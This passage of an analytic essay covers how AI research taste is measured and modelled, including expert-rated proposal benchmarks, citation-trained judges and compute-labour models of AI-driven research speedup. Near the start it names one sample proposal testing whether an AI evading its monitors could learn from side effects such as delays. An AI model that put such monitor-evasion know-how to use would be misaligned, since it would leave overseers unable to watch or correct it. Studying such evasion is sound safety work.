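TasteVal gives every Researcher a problem and a score to improve, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose the problem. That part of research taste is much harder to measure. Suppose one team spends a year making small models more accurate and another spends it making them cheaper to run. Both teams can succeed by their own measure, and no benchmark shows which one chose the better problem.

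Much of the evidence is also missing, because nobody finds out what would have come of the problems researchers passed over. Baig and colleagues add that some research concerns the risks of future AI systems, so there is nothing yet to check it against.

This makes problem choice hard to train as well. Wen and colleagues could fine-tune a model on thousands of pairs of ideas because published results showed which idea in each pair had performed better. For problem choice, researchers have to use a substitute for the right answer, such as expert preferences, later citations or the work a field goes on to do.

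### What experienced researchers prefer

TASTE uses 135 AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal would test whether an AI system trying to evade its monitors could learn anything useful from side effects such as delays. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

At first, when two of the researchers each had a preference between the same two proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore added a discussion. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then split into two pairs, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers from different pairs, so nobody could raise it by persuading their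 partner.

| Judgements compared | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All, same question | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence, same question | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least 2 apart, same question | 46% | 83% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least 2 apart, different questions | 59% | 79% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, only where a researcher reported strong confidence, so perhaps it mainly taught researchers which of their opinions to trust. The samples are small, however. The 83% comes from 18 comparisons, and the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be chance. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so any real improvement came from the conversation and not just from combining two opinions.

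For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. In the resulting 92 pairs, the same proposal scored higher with researchers in the other discussion pair an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate often combines scores from two people, because few researchers had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

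Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two researchers each find it with probability *a*, making unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 77% then means each researcher is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match only 87% of the labels. At the original 53% agreement, both figures would fall to 62%. A benchmark built from those first scores could hardly have distinguished an excellent judge from a poor one.

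Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, at 60%. The lowest score was 41% and the average was 52%. If 19 people guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best score would average about 60% and the worst about 40%, so the models' scores as a whole look much like guessing. Fable 5 may have some skill, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

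Part of the models' difficulty was that they often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told both them and the researchers not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models rose by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69% even with the questions visible, against about 76% for the researchers.

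One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a high score could partly reflect skill at predicting that researcher's preferences.

Another objection is that the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models couldn't. TASTE's developers reply that every model they tested reasons before answering, and that a capable model should make better use of its thinking time by reasoning in its own way than by following a script to imitate a conversation. They accept that, strictly speaking, the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked.

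Before discussion, researchers' confident judgements with a clear gap agreed 59% of the time on proposals for different questions. Under the same assumptions, each researcher would be right about 71% of the time, and someone that accurate would match about 66% of TASTE's final labels. The margin of error on each model's score is about ten points, so TASTE can't show whether Fable 5 is worse than a researcher working alone. Extra reasoning also doesn't fully replace a second reader, who may know something the first one doesn't.

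Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements from the researchers' recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. Experiments could in principle settle those, so better research intuition would also help with choosing problems. But in 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty, and experiments can't show how much each should count.

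### What later papers cite

Citations offer a way to measure problem choice without assembling a panel of experts. TastyBench, released in December 2025, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations:

*V*(*t*) = d*C*/d*t*

Here *C* is the paper's total number of citations at time *t*. In practice, the velocity is the slope of a straight line fitted to the citation counts. The reasoning is that other researchers will quickly cite a method that removes an obstacle for many of them.

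TastyBench started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept 38 that proposed better algorithms for reasoning tasks. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the resulting ranking was checked against how quickly the papers had actually gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when asked directly which idea would gain citations faster.

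No human researchers tried the task, so the developers conclude only that the models' taste is not superhuman. The task may also be unusually hard. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the models had to rank successful papers against one another, with no obvious failures to reject.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, report much higher accuracy. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one paper. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing the more cited one. In testing, an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the more cited paper whichever one came first.

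Training raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, which had no such training. The Qwen3 model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period. Its accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores also rose, from 76.8% to 88.5%. The improvement remained when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same professor and when they matched papers by topic, so the model learned more than which names and subjects attract citations.

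But abstracts describe finished work and usually mention the results, while a team choosing a problem doesn't yet know whether the project will succeed. TastyBench removed information about results. Citations also measure how much other researchers use a paper, which is only part of its importance. A paper in a crowded field has more people who might cite it than an equally good paper in a field with few researchers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first.

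They then used a small version of their judge to train models that propose research ideas. A model was given a published paper and proposed several follow-up projects. The judge compared each idea with all the others, and the reward for each idea was the share of comparisons it won. In a vote by three leading language models, the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas won against those from the same model before this training in 81.5% of cases.

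Most of this improvement didn't depend on citations. An otherwise identical model, trained with a judge that had never learned from citation data, won 73.0% of its comparisons. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the models may simply have learned to write proposals that other language models rate highly.

### Checking ideas against the future

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives a reason to distrust language models as judges of ideas. A Llama model generated 100 research ideas with access to papers published before June 2023 and another 100 from topic names alone. A second model gave the two sets nearly identical average ratings, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for work similar to each idea, and found a match for 81% of the ideas generated with access to papers and 42% of the others.

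Each matching paper received a score:

score = 0.6 × (citations, scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 (if it appeared at a top conference)

Each idea received the score of its best match, or zero if it had none. On average, ideas written with access to papers scored 2.5 times as high as the others. But their median score was 0.403, which almost certainly consists of 0.4 for the conference and close to zero for citations. The scores therefore mainly reflect whether something similar reached a top conference.

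Llama also had some information from after the cut-off, because its training data ran until December 2023, six months later. IP-Adapter, a tool for controlling image generators and one of Jiang's main examples of a successful match, first appeared in August 2023, within those six months.

Among the ideas written with access to papers, the ones the second model rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, but the scoring method would make this result likely even if they didn't, because an original idea is less likely to resemble work that other people publish soon afterwards. In TASTE, by contrast, researchers tended to prefer the proposals that models considered more novel, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51. The two studies used different topics and models, but training a system to do better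 by one study's standard could make it do worse by the other's.

### What a field does next

A field can also pursue many directions at once, so *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared whole sets of AI proposals with everything a research community published from January to August 2026. The researchers gave AI agents a library that ended in 2025 and covered one of four areas, such as code generation or automated research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and each set in the main experiment held 300.

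The first comparison measures whether the proposals build on the same earlier work as the papers. The similarity of two reference lists is the number of works they share divided by the number of different works on both lists together. If a proposal cites 20 works, a paper cites 30 and they share 10, the similarity is 10/40, or 0.25. Zhong and colleagues found the closest paper for every proposal and the closest proposal for every paper, then combined the two averages:

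citation matching = 2*XY*/(*X* + *Y*)

*X* is the average similarity for the proposals, and *Y* is the average for the papers. If all the proposals resembled work in one small area of the field, *X* could be high, but *Y* and the combined score would be low.

To compare ideas, a language model summarised every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and recorded which headings matched. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction *p* of human papers match another human paper on a heading, that heading has a weight of −log₂ *p*, which is 2 if a quarter of papers match and 5 if only 1 in 32 do. Idea matching is the weighted share of the human papers' headings that at least one proposal matches.

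Zhong and colleagues also measured citation diversity and idea diversity. Citation diversity is high when proposals cite enough works and don't keep citing the same ones. Idea diversity is the weighted share of a proposal's headings that aren't repeated in similar proposals from the same set. When assigned a topic, four of the six models had up to three times the citation diversity of the human papers, but no set of proposals reached the human level of idea diversity.

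The 2026 papers had idea-matching scores of only 11–14% with one another. The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Part of the gap comes from comparing 300 proposals with up to 5,188 papers, since a larger set is more likely to contain a close match. But when Zhong and colleagues generated as many proposals as there were papers, matching rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. The human researchers also had the advantage of seeing what happened in 2026, which the agents' library didn't cover.

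The models found broad directions more easily than specific ideas. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered most of the tasks and methods that the community worked on, but only about half of the community's combinations of the two. It matched the specific problem of 3.1% of the human papers and the approach of 0.3%, while other human papers matched 19.1% and 4.5%. The model was therefore far below the human level on specific problems and proportionally further behind on approaches. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, reached roughly a third of the human level in every category.

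For example, some models divide their parameters into specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Loading an expert that isn't already in fast memory causes a delay. A human-written paper proposed training the model to reuse recently loaded experts. One AI proposal was to predict which experts the model would need and load them early, without changing the model. This didn't match the paper's approach, but that doesn't make it a worse idea.

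### Is it a fault to disagree with researchers?

A judge better than today's researchers would sometimes disagree with them, and all these measures would count some of its best decisions as mistakes. If TASTE's labels are 87% accurate, a perfect judge would score 87%, and a model that copied every human error would score 100%. Training a model to raise its score could eventually make its judgement worse.

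However, this doesn't explain the current low scores. Under the same assumptions, a model that matches 60% of the labels is right only about 64% of the time. A much better judge than the researchers would still agree with them on most pairs, unless the researchers shared a serious bias that their agreement with each other hid.

Low matching in *IdeaTaste* is harder to interpret, because a good proposal can go unmatched if nobody took it up. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked 11 reviewers to assess 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which were which. The table shows idea matching averaged over the four areas, when agents had assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals. The reviewers' scores run from 0 to 100.

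| Source | Idea matching | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 49.5 | 70.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 | 58.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 | 61.7 |

The AI models that matched more human ideas generally received lower quality ratings. This may be because vague proposals match more easily, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test that. Small differences in the ratings mean little with only 16 proposals per model, but Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings, which strongly suggests that agreement with human ideas shouldn't be treated as quality.

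AI proposals that matched no human paper had an average score for expected success of 46.6, compared with 54.2 for those that did match. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But the reviewers come from the community whose choices are in question, and they identified 86% of AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores. The human ideas also came from finished papers, whose authors could already have dropped whatever failed.

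In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two AI-written proposals to a real selection meeting for a research fellowship at Anthropic, without telling the selectors about the AI's role. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. The researchers had picked both from a set of 40, so even the better result depended partly on human judgement.

To find out whether a model is wrong when it disagrees with researchers, a laboratory would have to carry out some proposals that the model rates highly and researchers reject. The results would show whether the projects worked, but researchers would still have to decide which of the successful ones had answered a question worth asking.

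### How this compares with choosing experiments

TasteVal shows that models can match or beat good researchers at choosing experiments on small, well-defined problems. There is no comparable evidence for choosing the problems themselves. But a compute multiplier of 2.3 and an agreement rate of 60% have no common scale, so nobody can calculate how much further behind models are at choosing problems.

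Claude Opus 5.0 is much more efficient than Claude Opus 4.5 at improving a known score, but its opinions of safety proposals are apparently not much closer to those of experienced researchers. On four TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn measured a multiplier of 0.14 for Opus 4.5 and 1.12 for Opus 5.0, an eightfold increase. On TASTE, the two models scored 54% and 51%, respectively. TASTE is so small that it could miss an improvement of several points, but it would probably have detected a large one.

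The difference may come from training. An experiment with a score gives a model a dependable signal to learn from, and a laboratory can produce more by running more experiments. For problem choice, citation data is plentiful but a poor guide to importance, and expert labels are scarce. Each researcher in TASTE spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and most of the resulting comparisons were still too unreliable to use.

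## Why output is limited while AI falls short of the best researchers

A company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher at once. If each copy chooses experiments about as well as an ordinary human researcher, the company gains a great deal of labour but no extra chips and no better judgement. How much more research it gets depends on how far the added labour can make up for the lack of extra chips and better judgement.

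### The compute ceiling

A simple formula shows how labour, compute and taste might interact:

output = 1 / (0.5/(*T* × *C*) + 0.5/*L*)

*C* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and *T* is research taste. All three start at 1, so output does too. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. It assumes that half the time on each piece of research goes to experiments and half to everything else, such as writing code. More compute or better taste shortens the experimental half, and more labour shortens the other. *TastyBench* also treats taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same compute.

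The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays at 1.

| Research labour | Output at *T* = 0.5 | Output at *T* = 1 | Output at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With unlimited labour, the term 0.5/*L* disappears and output is 2 × *T* × *C*, or 2*T* when compute stays at 1. Ten times the labour already brings the original team close to its maximum output, and after that only more compute or better taste can raise output much. In the first column, a team with unlimited labour but half the original taste produces no more than the company's original team.

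Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, considered an AI that codes better than any human engineer. They supposed that it would make coding about 100 times as fast, but guessed that research as a whole would go only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

If coding and the other work never overlapped, coding would have to take up 81% of the time for research to go five times as fast. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also count gains from changing priorities. A company normally splits its chips between projects, so one team's experiments run while another team writes code. If code took almost no time to write, the company could presumably give more of its chips to the best project.

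AI researchers have mostly agreed that chips would be the obstacle. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews about a future with abundant AI labour, most interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that chips already held research back, because a backlog of experiments was waiting to run.

### How high is the ceiling?

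The formula above assumes that labour is a poor substitute for compute. A more general version, with taste left out for the moment, lets that assumption vary:

throughput = (0.5 × *C*^*ρ* + 0.5 × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Throughput is the rate at which a project completes experiments. When *ρ* is −1, this equation is the earlier formula with *T* = 1. As *ρ* approaches zero, labour makes up for missing compute more easily. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses an equation of this form, and its developers' median estimate of *ρ* is −0.155. The equal weights in the next table are again illustrative.

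| Research labour | Throughput if *ρ* = −1 | Throughput if *ρ* = −0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | 2 | about 87 |

So a modest change in one parameter raises the ceiling from 2 to 87, but a project would need an unrealistically large amount of labour to get near 87. The AI Futures model also assumes that coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so 100 times as many coders count as only about 10 times as much labour. That would put throughput at 2.9 in this example.

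The developers' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. It is so wide because the estimates come from asking what would happen in hypothetical situations no company has ever been in, such as a project with infinite labour. I would therefore be wary of any argument that depends on this maximum speedup being close to 2 times, or far from it.

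The group's earlier forecast, published with AI 2027, treated labour as the only input to better AI software. Adding experiment compute as a second input made the predicted date for fully automated coding about a year later.

### More ideas don't replace judgement

Cheap labour can also produce more ideas to choose from. Under the bell-curve assumption that Bansal and colleagues used, if a predictor scores *n* ideas and the team runs the one with the highest score, that idea on average beats a typical one by:

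expected gain = *r* × expected maximum of *n* draws

The gain is measured in standard deviations of quality, and *r* is the correlation between the predictor's scores and the true quality of the ideas. The expected maximum is how far above average the best of *n* random ideas is expected to be. It is 2.5 standard deviations for 100 ideas and 3.9 for 10,000.

Studies usually report pairwise accuracy instead of *r*. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, one converts to the other:

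accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Gain from the best-looking of 100 ideas | Gain from the best-looking of 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

The system Wen and colleagues trained scored 77% on published ideas and about 64% on unpublished ones, so the two middle rows cover a realistic range.

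With a predictor that is 60% accurate, generating a hundred times as many ideas raises the gain from 0.8 to 1.2. Improving the predictor to 77% accuracy raises the gain to 1.9 with the original number of ideas. A team would need about a billion ideas to reach 1.9 with the 60% predictor.

Extra ideas help so little because the idea a weak predictor ranks first is usually there mainly because its score is too high. A larger pool contains better ideas, but also ones that are more badly overrated. If each score is the idea's true quality plus an unrelated error, then at 60% accuracy about 90% of the top idea's lead comes from the error.

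The calculation assumes 10,000 unrelated ideas, which favors the larger pool. Zhong and colleagues found that AI proposals tend to repeat one another more than human papers do, so 10,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent ideas.

### What heavy-tailed payoffs change

A few research ideas may be worth far more than they would be if value followed a bell curve. Suppose each standard deviation of quality multiplies an idea's value by 2.7. Then the top 1% of ideas are each worth at least ten times as much as the median idea. The figures below compare the chosen idea with the average idea.

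| Pairwise accuracy | Value of the best-looking of 100 ideas | Value of the best-looking of 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1 times average | 3.1 times average |
| 77% | 5.2 times average | 13.9 times average |

Better prediction still helps more than having more ideas, by 5.2 to 3.1, but each now increases the benefit of the other. Having a hundred times as many ideas multiplies the value of the weak predictor's choice by about 1.5 and that of the better predictor's choice by 2.7.

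With even heavier tails, the number of ideas can matter a great deal. If the chance that an idea is worth more than *v* falls in proportion to 1/*v*², having a hundred times as many ideas typically makes the best one worth ten times as much. A team gets this gain only if its predictor identifies the exceptional idea, and past experiments are least useful for judging exceptional ideas.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a small example of the same problem. A laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. This assumes that they all make the same choices, which is closer to the truth for copies of one AI model than for people with different backgrounds.

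### Ideas beyond the AI's reach

So far, a good enough stroke of luck could still lead a weak researcher to any idea on the list. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suppose instead that some ideas are out of an AI's reach however long it searches. Both work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They compare research to picking apples, with the AI agent as a robot that is cheap to run but can't reach the top of the tree:

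apples remaining = *λ* × exp(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) × exp(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

Here *λ* is the share of apples that the agent can reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are spending on humans and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples per unit of spending. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high apples, which only humans can pick.

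Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them five times as fast per dollar as a human does (*r*ₐ = 5 and *r*ₕ = 1).

| Spending | Apples picked by humans alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.44 | 36% | 36% |
| 1 | 63% | 40% |
| 3 | 95% | 40% |

The agent leads at first, then runs out of apples while the human keeps going. A project that can use both should start with agents and switch to humans when the next dollar brings the same return from either. Cunningham and Shetty calculate the switching point:

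spending on agents before the switch = (1/*r*ₐ) × ln(*λ*(*r*ₐ − *r*ₕ) / ((1 − *λ*)*r*ₕ))

In the example, this comes to about 0.2 units. By then the agents have picked five eighths of the apples they can reach. Having them search for the rest isn't worthwhile, because humans will find some of those apples while searching the whole tree.

After the switch, each unit of human effort still picks 63% of the remaining apples, just as it would have without the agents' contribution. The agents therefore give the project a one-time saving in human work. In the example, they save 0.29 units of human effort at a cost of 0.2. Even free agents that picked every low apple could save only 0.51 units (−ln(1 − *λ*)/*r*ₕ).

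In the apple-picking model, progress jumps when a more capable agent arrives and then returns to its old rate until the next one, whereas in the usual economic models of AI research, a better AI makes progress permanently faster. If a new agent could reach 60% of the apples instead of 40%, it could save at most another 0.41 units of human effort. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to be smoother, partly because companies release new models often and partly because human discoveries open up new ideas that agents can reach.

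They use reports of AI systems improving well-studied algorithms to estimate how much progress the agents can make. In one passage they put it at about a week of professional work as of March 2026, citing one researcher's tentative judgement of a single task. In another they put it at around a month, which they call a very loose reading of the evidence. Newer models may get further. Running the same agent twice wouldn't give two weeks' worth of progress, because the first run would already have made most of the easy improvements.

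The mix of easy and hard improvements also varies by area. Both kinds appear in a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. One record came from Muon, the product of original research, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Another change simply lowered one setting from 30 to 15. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that the improvements left in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, are mostly hard ones, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect more easy ones in areas such as prompting, where agents can try many variations cheaply.

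*Does AI speed up research?*, a commentary on the economics of AI, takes the model to imply that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The model can't support that conclusion, because it assumes from the start that AI's reach is limited. It defines a low apple as any idea an agent can pick, and an idea could be too high for reasons unrelated to taste, such as needing months of uninterrupted work. The model also leaves out scarce compute and the ways agents help humans reach high apples sooner.

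### From automated coder to superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures model combines compute and taste in a single forecast. Its first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The developers define it as an AI that, given 5% of a present-day project's compute, would let the project go as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI.

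The next stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the research taste of the top human researcher. People are then no longer needed for AI research. Between these two milestones, coding is cheap and fast, but the best human researchers still choose better experiments than the AI. Further coding improvements matter less and less because the project is already short of compute.

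In the model, a project's research effort is its taste multiplied by its experiment throughput. The time between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher therefore depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated, and how quickly that taste improves. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts were 2030 for the first milestone and 2031 for the second, so he expected the period of limited gains to be short.

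Kokotajlo and Lifland had earlier estimated how much the second milestone adds. They guessed that research would go five times as fast with a superhuman coder and 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have top-level taste. Otherwise they expected taste to lag behind, because code is easier to check than research. One training task they suggested to close the gap was predicting the results of experiments in advance.

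### How much better are the best researchers?

The gain from top-level taste depends on how much better the best human researchers' taste is than that of the rest. In the AI Futures model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. With the same throughput, the top researcher would make progress 3.7 times as fast as the median one.

There is very little evidence for this part of the model. The developers assume that taste grows by a constant factor with each standard deviation of ability, and they checked this against a survey of 12 people. In the answers, growth per standard deviation was about the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The ratio of the two was 1.01 if the respondents had a field of 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. The answers fit the assumption well, but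 they are opinions, and nobody measured how productive any researcher was.

Other guesses are higher. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* includes the view that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best. We can't infer the size of the skill gap from salaries. Epoch AI notes that superstar researchers earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but argues that a small difference in skill could explain the difference in pay. One researcher's work can improve a product with a billion users, and a company can't replace that researcher with two who are slightly worse.

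The AI Futures model also assumes that AI takes over from every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and that the project's overall taste is an average. The table below shows how much the project gains if the AI's taste simply replaces that of the weaker researchers, with the gap of 3.7 in the middle column and a gap of 10 in the last.

| Taste of the AI | Project's taste if the gap is 3.7 | Project's taste if the gap is 10 |
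|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 1.12 times as high | 1.15 times as high |
| 90th percentile | 1.6 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.4 times as high | 7.6 times as high |

An AI with the taste of a median researcher barely helps, because the project already has people who choose experiments better, and they account for much of its progress. Most of the gain comes as the AI improves from the 90th percentile of researchers to the top, whichever estimate of the gap between researchers is right.

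A simple average probably understates the best researchers' influence. They often set the direction for everyone else, so the taste guiding a project may already be better than its average member's. In that case, an AI at the 90th percentile would add less than the table suggests.

Taste scores from different models aren't interchangeable, either. In *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated plan for a simulation of AI research, a team with taste *T* draws *T* experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the highest payoff for the time it takes. With the heavy-tailed values used above and experiments of equal length, doubling *T* from 1 to 2 raises the average payoff by only 52%.

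### Moving compute or choosing cheaper research

Large AI companies divide their chips between research, serving customers, and training the models they release. If research becomes more valuable, a company could respond to the compute ceiling by giving research more of its chips.

Shifting more computing power to experiments helps only up to a point. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assigned 35% of a leading company's computing power to experiments, so giving them all of it would multiply experiment compute by 2.9. The AI Futures model raises compute to the power 0.65 to reflect diminishing returns, so this increase would count as only a doubling. The company would also have no chips left to serve customers, train its next model or run its AI researchers. Buying more chips has no such limit, but it takes time and money, and a rival can do the same.

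Choosing research that needs less compute may be more promising. Companies developed their current research habits when skilled labour was expensive. With almost free labour, they could pursue directions that need a lot of careful thought but few large runs. They could also use the labour to speed up training code or design smaller experiments that give the same answer. In the compute ceiling formula, halving the compute per experiment has the same effect as doubling *C*.

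The AI Futures model leaves this possibility out, and Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gives that as a reason to expect somewhat faster progress than the model predicts. The possibility is a serious objection to any fixed ceiling, but somebody still has to judge which small-scale experiments to trust. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one or clash with other parts of the system, and finding that out can require a full-size run.

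### Pooling the judgement of many copies

If one copy of an AI model has mediocre taste, perhaps a thousand copies could vote. Averaging works well when forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose each copy's forecasts have a correlation of *r* with the true results, and any two copies' forecasts have a correlation of *s* with each other. With a very large number of copies, the correlation of the average forecast with the results approaches:

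*r*/√*s*

If each copy judges 60% of pairs correctly (*r* = 0.31), averaging their forecasts raises accuracy to only 61% when the forecasts are very similar (*s* = 0.8), but to 69% when *s* = 0.3. Copies of the same model learned from the same data and probably share most of their mistakes, so their *s* is likely to be nearer 0.8. A company might do better by combining models with different training, or by giving each copy different evidence to study.

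The same reasoning applies to a human and an AI working together. Suppose each judges about 67% of pairs correctly. The average of their forecasts is right for about 72% of pairs if their mistakes are unrelated, and for about 68% if *s* is 0.8. So an AI that is no better than the human can still improve the human's choices. The AI Futures model doesn't include this benefit, because in that model an AI either replaces a researcher or doesn't.

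The apple-picking model allows a different kind of partnership, in which agents work through the easy ideas, leaving people free to look for hard ones. Both kinds of partnership would raise output before AI matches the best researchers, but the pace would still depend partly on how fast people can read, think and decide.

### Taste comes from experience and goes out of date

The objections so far treat taste as a fixed quantity that a company can pool, but *You Can't Skip Exploration* treats it as a feel that researchers develop by seeking out informative experiences. On this view, an AI can't acquire excellent taste just by becoming generally more intelligent. It needs to see many more experiments, learn more from each one, or make up for weak taste with a great deal of reasoning. Extra reasoning probably has steeply diminishing returns until new results come in.

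Taste also loses value as research moves on, because lessons from old systems apply less well to new ones. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a month and each lesson stays useful for a year. At any time, the team can draw on about 1,200 relevant experiments. Now suppose AI doubles the pace of progress.

- If progress doubles because the team runs 200 experiments a month, each lesson lasts six months and the team still has 1,200 relevant experiments.
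- If progress doubles because the team chooses its 100 experiments better, each lesson still lasts only six months and the team has just 600 relevant experiments.

Better choices therefore reduce the experience available for the next choices, unless each experiment also yields more information. Well-chosen experiments may yield more, which makes the second case pessimistic. Lessons probably also stay useful for longer in some areas of AI research than in others.

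One clear advantage of AI systems is that a company can give every copy of a model the records of all its experiments, whereas a human researcher learns mostly from their own projects. Claude Opus 5 became much better at ranking experiments when it received records of past experiments, and records from other projects also helped. A company could add textbooks and interviews with its best researchers, although much of what those researchers know has never been written down.

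Existing records provide a large boost only once. After that, the AI needs results from the systems that people and AI are building now, and the number of those results depends on experiment compute. A company could get more results by running small experiments that use little compute, but it would still learn slowly about how the largest models behave.

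## What AI researchers produced in 2026

If chips and judgement limit what AI researchers can add, a company should see only a modest speedup even when AI systems do much of its research. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that allow a first test of this prediction. Other researchers gave AI agents whole research problems and compared the results with human work. Interpreting these results requires knowing who set the problem, chose the experiments and judged whether the work had succeeded.

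### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works on clearly specified research tasks set by people, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide what to scale up, so the system can be very useful without much research intuition.

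By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, since an agent can run for eight hours and achieve very little.

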